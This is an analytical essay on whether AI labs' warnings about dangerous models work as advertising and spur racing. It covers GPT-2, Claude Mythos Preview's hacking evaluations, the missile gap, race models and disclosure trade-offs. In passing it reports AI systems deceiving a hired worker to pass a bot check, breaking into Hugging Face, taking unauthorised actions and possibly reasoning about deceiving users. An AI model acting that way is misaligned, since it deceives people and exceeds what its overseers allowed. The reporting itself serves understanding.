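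Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggested that labs may publish frightening results because such results are "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example came from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's training, failures and safety tests. OpenAI described how GPT-4 persuaded a worker hired online to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, but didn't mention the prompts and human help involved. Quanta also pointed out that companies volunteer these reports, though that has been less true since January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to publish safety information about new frontier models.

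Critics can also advertise a model's power. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about how powerful its product is and then attacks the company for having that much power.

### Why a true warning can be the better advertisement

People arguing about these warnings often confuse whether a warning is true with whether it rewards racing. A warning can be true and still bring in money that pays for faster development, while officials frightened by a false warning can delay a harmless model.

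A warning may even work better as an advertisement if it is true. Suppose customers think there is a 30% chance that a lab's model is well ahead of its rivals, and that a lab with such a model would announce a dangerous breakthrough 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a lab with an ordinary model. By Bayes' rule, an announcement raises their estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. If labs with ordinary models made such announcements just as often, the estimate would stay at 30%.

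Suppose independent testers then examine the model, and they would confirm the lab's claim 95% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Their confirmation would raise the estimated probability that the claim is true from 63% to 94%. Critics are right to ask for independent tests, but passing them advertises the model more convincingly than the lab's own statements could.

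### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting the next word, on 14 February 2019. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company claimed GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and had set records on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling without training for any of them. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation and spam.

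OpenAI published much stronger evidence of GPT-2's ability than of its danger. It released a technical paper, sample texts and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size. OpenAI disclosed that the best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries. The company had no experiment showing that anyone could use GPT-2 to deceive people on a large scale. Newspapers nevertheless reported that the model might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce it.

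OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. It published the full model on 5 November, after giving four research groups early access to study it. By then it had some evidence about the danger from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, in which people rated texts by the full model 6.9 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.7 for the version half its size. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

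Other researchers caught up with GPT-2 within months. In May 2019, a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model of the same size that could write fake news and detect it. In August, recent Brown University graduates Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own copy of the full GPT-2, at an estimated computing cost of $50,000. The same month, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had trained a model more than five times as large.

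OpenAI's warning may have encouraged some of this work, particularly Grover, whose creators wanted a defence against machine-written propaganda. But researchers were already building larger language models before February 2019, and Nvidia had a commercial motive because it sells chips. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the warning sped anyone up.

The effect on investment is also uncertain. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, so there was no customer demand to measure. In March it set up a company that could take outside investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. In June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had emailed its chief executive to say he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. The email later became public in a US antitrust case against Google. A warning could have added to the publicity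 around OpenAI's work, but Scott's argument was based on what rivals could build and didn't depend on that publicity.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI was sincere. It had predicted in its charter in April 2018, ten months before GPT-2, that safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic claimed the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

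Anthropic published more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code and run experiments. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

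In the clearest comparison, researchers had models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment.

Readers had to take much of the rest on trust because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic kept their details secret to avoid helping attackers. For some flaws, it published a hash, a short code computed from the text of a report. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. A match would show that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the report was correct.

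Eleven outside organisations joined the project at its launch, including Apple, JPMorganChase, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave model access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 14 April, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests, and opened it to thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this a direct response to Anthropic. But OpenAI had launched the access programme in February, as Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, and it said it was preparing for more capable models in the next few months. Much of this work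 was probably already under way. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the timing, and it gave OpenAI a reason to show that it trusted more customers with a powerful tool.

There is less evidence that the announcement made rivals train stronger models. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both substantially exceeded its forecast for hacking ability. But the acceleration had begun before Anthropic's warning. The institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for that ability from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

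Nobody has isolated the announcement's effect on Anthropic's sales or investment. The company passed OpenAI in business customers that month, but most of those customers couldn't use Mythos Preview. Its record share sale came seven months later, when investors had newer models and two more quarters of revenue to consider.

### Were the claims about Mythos true?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in comments reported by the BBC that Anthropic had not published the rate of false positives, which are reports of flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Without that rate, a tool that produces 1,000 reports could have found 900 flaws or 90, and somebody has to check every report to find out. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* added that the model's 244-page system card contained neither a false-positive rate nor a count of the flaws.

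Carlini and colleagues had partly answered this in April. They focused on flaws in how programs use memory, because an automatic tool can confirm that these are real. Using that tool, they had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. They relied on contractors to judge severity, and the contractors' rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports. Neither figure is an error rate for the thousands of flaws in the headline.

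Better figures came later, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) and in Garrity's analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Published | Who judged the reports | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Contractors working for Anthropic | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports |
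| May 2026 | Mostly outside security firms | Of 1,752 reports that the model rated high or critical, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical |
| Nearly five months after launch | People who maintain the software | Rated 51.3% of findings high or critical, while Claude had rated 91.5% of the same findings that way |

Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but it often overstated their severity. The three samples differ, so they don't measure a steady decline. Maintainers may also have reasons to play down flaws in their own software.

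Garrity doubted even the claim that most reports were real. Anthropic's public ledger listed 2,736 of its 26,153 findings, and more of these were withdrawn or duplicates (247) than fixed (202). But those 247 made up only 9% of the ledger. Even if all of them were mistakes, that would roughly match Anthropic's stated accuracy of 91.4%. The final share could be higher, because maintainers hadn't settled most of the remaining reports. Results were worse for curl, a widely used program led by Daniel Stenberg. Of the five findings Mythos reported, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw.

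In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Mythos had faced an easier job than a real attacker would, because a demonstration was run with sandboxing turned off. Sandboxing keeps a compromised program away from the rest of a computer. He also wrote that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. But he also thought the demonstration showed that governments needed better rules.

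The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. A reader replied that, without the data, Schneier couldn't know that Anthropic's claim was false either.

In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that companies reduce human intelligence to the performance of economically useful tasks when they call AI "superhuman". A warning phrased in those terms can make people think too highly of a model even if it reports test results accurately, such as the number of software flaws Mythos found.

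Governments wanted someone other than Anthropic to check Mythos, and the AI Security Institute had early access to it. The institute had run the same kinds of test since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos was a step up over previous models at a time when models' cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly.

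The details partly support Marcus. On fairly simple hacking exercises, Mythos Preview did about as well as GPT-5.4 and other leading models, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* Mythos stood out more in a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, where it was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result may not carry over to a well-protected company.

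Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in six of ten attempts in May and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. These tests measured attacks, while Schneier's claim was about finding flaws. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

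In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the attack. HAWK's designers, who had every reason to reject a false alarm, withdrew their proposal the next day.

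Khlaaf was right that Anthropic's April evidence was incomplete, and later checks showed that the model had rated many flaws as more severe than they were. But the central warning, that AI had become much better at long and difficult attacks, was true. The model's success would also have helped convince customers that Anthropic was ahead.

### What it cost to hold the model back

If Anthropic only wanted publicity, it could have published the same frightening results and sold the model to everyone. Instead it restricted access, which meant giving up profit from a general release. If that profit would have been $300 million a month, for example, waiting five months would cost $1.5 billion, and the publicity would have to bring in more than that to make up for the delay.

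The true cost may have been much lower. A lab that is short of chips can't serve every customer, so a large new model would take computing power away from products it already sells. Credits also cost a lab less than their face value, and they introduced some of the world's largest companies to an expensive model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it wrote, five times the prices of Opus 4.6.

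Anthropic also planned to sell similar models more widely once it had better safeguards. In May it wrote that no company, including itself, could yet prevent people from misusing such models to cause severe harm. By October, security professionals who qualified for its verification programme could use a later version, Mythos 5.1. Holding the model back was a precaution, but it also delayed sales. It was a costlier signal than a press release, though outsiders can't tell how much costlier without knowing the company's profits and spare computing power.

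Restrictions can also send customers elsewhere. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). This was a small case of displacement, caused by the safeguards rather than by publicity about the danger.

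### The missile gap

Governments can reward racing on a far larger scale than customers can, and they may do so to counter a danger that doesn't exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962.

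Critics accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap" to open. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of secret spy-plane photographs that he couldn't publish. John F. Kennedy attacked the administration over the gap as a senator and again in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The United States was in fact ahead. In February 1961, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. But in March, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. In September, analysts using photographs from the first spy satellites estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

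In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball argued that the size of the missile force owed more to domestic politics and bargaining with the armed services than to the Soviet threat. Kennedy had promised a stronger defence, and the Air Force wanted many more missiles than it got. The false alarm had helped prompt Kennedy's promise, but the Air Force would have asked for missiles without it. By the time Kennedy's officials learned that the alarm was false, it was one of several reasons to continue the build-up.

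An alarm about AI could be harder to correct than one about missiles. Satellite photographs eventually let Kennedy's analysts count missiles, but a photograph can't show how capable a model is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same model and disagree about who was ahead.

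The comparison is imperfect because warnings of a missile gap were about a rival's weapons, whereas Anthropic was warning about its own model, which American officials could ask to test.

### Talking about a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody is racing. Politicians who fear losing have less patience for careful debate about a technology's risks. Other countries may hear the talk, conclude that a race has begun and join it. If they do, developers have a reason to neglect safety, and competition could lead to conflict. They wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared opportunity that countries could develop together.

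In its Mythos announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities made it more important for the United States and allied countries to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and that governments had to help them keep it. Anthropic thus told officials directly that a dangerous model was also strategically valuable.

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that may have moved officials towards racing. He warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it would be dangerous, and that the United States had to build it before China did. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the country develop artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The recommendation was not binding, and the commission might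 have made it without Aschenbrenner's essays, since its job was to look for threats from China.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help push China into one. They recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with other countries. Their reasons include the risks that the United States loses the race, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of the AI.

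### What the White House did with the warnings

The Trump administration was committed to racing before Anthropic announced Mythos. Its July 2025 AI plan was called *Winning the Race*. On 21 January 2026, Trump said the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". Experts put the lead at a few months, according to *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026).

Government policy on AI became stricter in several ways after April, whereas it should have become more permissive if the alarm over Mythos had pushed the government further towards racing. An article published by Senator Banks's office (2026) says that Trump postponed an executive order on AI because it might hurt American competitiveness with China. Less than two weeks later, he signed an order asking companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release. The Washington Post's *As China advances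 in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that officials also delayed the public release of the newest American models for several weeks because they feared that hackers would use them.

The warning appears to have slowed some releases, although the government still wanted to win. Its argument about China delayed the order but didn't stop it. The release delays applied to finished models, so they may have done little to slow the training of new ones.

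In September, executives made more ambitious requests, including Amodei's call to slow the industry down. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising the fears and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He said some guardrails were possible but gave no details.

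Ten days later, Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI threatened global security, and they asked for shared rules. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down before and would again. On 24 September, before meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules.

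Trump went further after the meeting and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes", a word he has also used for climate change, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said that advocates of slowing down wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He also rejected working with China on AI, saying that a country in the lead should not "open it up".

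Trump had made almost the same claim about China in January, before Mythos or the executives' speeches. In July he told an audience that whoever won the AI race would probably win overall, the South China Morning Post reported. The September warnings therefore can't have created his position, and he seems to have used the race as a reason to reject them.

Kennedy cited the missile gap to argue that the United States had to build faster because it was behind, while Trump argued that it must not slow down on AI because it was ahead. Since both reached the same conclusion from opposite facts, whether the country is ahead or behind may influence the policy less than leaders claim.

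Even so, the labs' warnings may have strengthened Trump's argument. His claim that the winner of AI "wins" makes sense only if AI becomes extremely powerful, and lab leaders had told governments for years that it would. Trump accepted that part of their message but dismissed the danger. People outside the White House can't rule out that the warnings made him more committed to winning without changing what he said in public.

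Chinese officials were suspicious for another reason. Shortly before the meeting, China's foreign ministry said American warnings about the speed of AI development would only disrupt efforts to govern it. The research firm Omdia thought Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. Anthropic's earlier demand for a "decisive lead" would not have reassured Beijing, because a country that is behind has good reason to suspect a call to slow down from someone who also says they must stay ahead.

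But the two governments did take some action on the danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, which was similar to part of what Amodei had asked for at the UN. On 25 September, the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents. A week later, Trump was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

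## When rivals use what a lab discloses

Critics who distrust a lab's publicity often ask it to publish more about what its models can do, how it trained them, how it guards against misuse and what has gone wrong. Rival labs read these disclosures too. They may learn that the race is close and cut their safety work to get ahead, or learn that something is technically possible and build their own version. Rivals, journalists and campaigners can also use an admission of failure against the lab that made it, and a lab that expects this has a reason to admit less.

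### A race with and without secrets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI and finds that the danger can grow when the teams know more about each other.

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

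A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities range from 0 to μ, and the larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions, which is a lot if μ is 1 and little if μ is 10.

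Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that gives up one percentage point of safety gains half a point in its chance of winning, but adds a point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to give up safety.

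If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8, and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2, because weak teams need to take more risk to have any chance of winning.

Now suppose both teams know that A has a capability of 1.6 and B has 1.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 1.3. B could beat that with a safety level of 0.19, which would give B a 19% chance of success instead of none. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety level to 0.1, which raises its score to 1.5. B can match that score only by taking no precautions at all. A then wins, but the chance of disaster is 90%, compared with 20% if both teams had kept their capabilities secret.

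Openness instead lowers the risk if B's capability is only 0.4. A knows it can take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster is zero. Under secrecy, A would not know how far ahead it was and would accept a 20% risk.

In general, the leader's safety level with full knowledge equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over their possible capabilities.

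| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing, since they had no idea how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Labs in 2026 know far more about their own models, so the effect of disclosure is the difference between the last two columns. Disclosure makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but safer when enmity is lower and cutting corners gives a big advantage, as in the last row.

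Full knowledge is more dangerous with more teams, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the second row rises to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should keep their knowledge private in some of these situations, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

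A was willing to give up nearly all its safety because the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018, objects to this assumption. The post compares the payoff in such a race to a cliff: a team just below the edge can gain the whole prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Without the cliff, moving resources from safety to speed pays only if

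(proportional fall in the chance of a safe result) ÷ (proportional rise in the chance of winning) < share of the prize's value lost if the rival wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, so a small lead no longer guarantees a win. A team's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 0, each team has a 50% chance. When *m* is very large, the highest score almost always wins, as in the original model. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50.

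Suppose the two close teams from before, with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, both start with complete safety. B, the weaker team, considers giving up a tenth of its safety to draw level.

| Decisiveness, *m* | B's chance of winning before the cut | After the cut | B's chance of winning safely before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| 50 | 1% | 50% | 1% | 45% |

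When luck matters a lot, B does better not to cut safety, even though it knows how close the race is. But if the race is decisive, B cuts safety, and A then has to respond.

Disclosure therefore makes teams more cautious if they turn out to be far apart and less cautious if they turn out to be close, and decisiveness determines which effect is larger overall. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, full knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) rose above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives only a modest advantage, but a team that dropped all its precautions would almost certainly beat an equal rival that was fully cautious.

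Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance during a failed test. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, and on balance the race becomes more dangerous. This version is closer to the situation of AI labs. In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, so the problem was not limited to the company that was ahead.

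The historical evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy for the American missile build-up after 1957, and think that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented it. But Kennedy continued the build-up after the supposed Soviet lead in missiles had proved false. Their example of harmful openness is Sputnik, which showed the United States that a close rival had moved ahead. Eisenhower revived a delayed satellite programme, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

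Their account of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important fission results. By 1942, American and British scientists were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. The war is an obvious alternative explanation for the spending and secrecy, because the United States had entered it in December 1941.

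For now, a small lead in AI doesn't decide much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model ability in November 2026, and said the frontier had changed hands "again". Google did not lose its business as a result. But a commenter on the 2018 post suggested that the bad incentives come from many small rewards instead of one final prize, because each improvement in capability brings in more money for the next. A lab in that position may be tempted to cut corners at every release.

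Knowing that a rival is close would be most dangerous if a lab also came to believe that the race was about to become decisive, perhaps because its models were taking over its research. Yet Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress can make it impossible for labs to pace themselves, since a rival can cheat without anyone noticing. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat by racing, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once and have no agreement to enforce. Publishing progress as part of an agreement to slow down is different from simply announcing that a lab is nearly level with the leader.

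In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. They also note that leading labs published capability results for years while continuing to invest in safety research, which the original model did not predict.

### What OpenAI's reasoning models gave away

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that, with one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam for school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

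OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. It published graphs showing that o1 improved steadily with more training and more time per answer. It did not publish the training algorithm or the data. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full version.

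Rivals thus learned that the approach worked and was worth a large investment, but they had to work out the method themselves. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, started from OpenAI's statement about reinforcement learning. Outsiders disagreed about the rest of the method. *o1 a technical primer* explored four hypotheses. One analyst first guessed that o1 searched among possible reasoning steps while answering, with a separate check on each step, but later argued in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that the searching might all happen during training.

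Even a vague announcement can save a rival time. Suppose a rival has four plausible methods, only one of which works, and needs three months to try each. Finding the one that works by trying them one after another takes seven and a half months on average. If the announcement rules out two, the average falls to four and a half.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November 2024, and Google released one in December. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model scored 79.8% on the same mathematics exam. DeepSeek's basic method was simple. The model attempted maths and coding problems, and a program rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without copying any human examples.

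DeepSeek might have developed R1 even without the o1 announcement. Its researchers had published the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before the announcement. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) credits R1's success to reinforcement learning, an efficient model design and clever engineering. The four months between the announcement and R1 are also about the average gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The announcement probably shortened DeepSeek's search for a method and made the cost easier to justify, but nobody knows by how much.

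Publishing the method did much more to spread it. In January 2025, *s1* (2025) noted that many had tried to replicate o1, but none had openly reproduced its clear improvement with more thinking time. After DeepSeek described R1's training in detail, other labs repeated the approach. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

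OpenAI was launching a product, and DeepSeek chose to publish its method without any campaign demanding it, so this is not a case of safety pressure backfiring. The episode shows how much rivals can gain from different kinds of information, but labs disclose the most useful kinds for their own commercial and scientific reasons.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without reading anything its developer has published. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. DeepSeek used R1 this way to improve several smaller models. The method works best when the stronger model's full reasoning is visible, because the weaker model can then imitate the steps as well as the final answer.

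*s1* shows how little disclosed reasoning it can take to train a capable model. It describes a model trained on only 1,000 examples of reasoning collected from one of Google's Gemini models, with a simple way to control how long it thought. The model was competitive with o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1. At the time, Google showed users the Gemini model's reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's.

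After R1 appeared, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, it acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added those answers deliberately. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, said in a *Nature* article republished by *Scientific American* that he couldn't be completely sure whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. But he thought other labs' results showed that DeepSeek's method was good enough to work without copying.

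Distillation requires access to a model, so a lab that sells its models is vulnerable even if it publishes nothing about them. Outsiders couldn't distil Claude Mythos Preview from its system card. Distillation is therefore a weak reason for a lab to withhold an incident report or a safety test.

The argument is stronger when critics ask to see a model's raw reasoning, which could reveal that the model is planning to deceive its users. OpenAI wanted to monitor o1's reasoning for signs of manipulation and admitted that hiding it from users had disadvantages. A lab could reduce the conflict by letting a few outside evaluators check the reasoning, without giving rivals thousands of examples.

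*Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that the abilities of the original model limit what distillation can achieve. Distillation therefore helps followers catch up more than it helps anyone advance the frontier. A leader may still speed up when a follower gets closer.

### Have labs become more secretive?

If openness hurts labs, we would expect them to disclose less over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found signs of this. It scored 13 AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Among frontier labs, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

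Part of the fall may come from changes in the Index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria. All the companies in the 2024 edition had submitted reports about themselves, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather information on six companies, including Anthropic. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores.

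Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models. They were more willing to publish tests of capabilities and risks. This fits a fear of helping competitors, who could copy a useful source of data or estimate the cost of matching a model. But lawsuits also give companies a reason to hide their data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had used, and a detailed list of sources would make such cases easier to bring.

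IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were generally more open. IBM also has fewer secrets that a frontier lab would want. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) that the researchers scored, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an outstanding one. That is evidence of a weak reward for openness rather than a punishment.

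### What happens to labs that report their own failures

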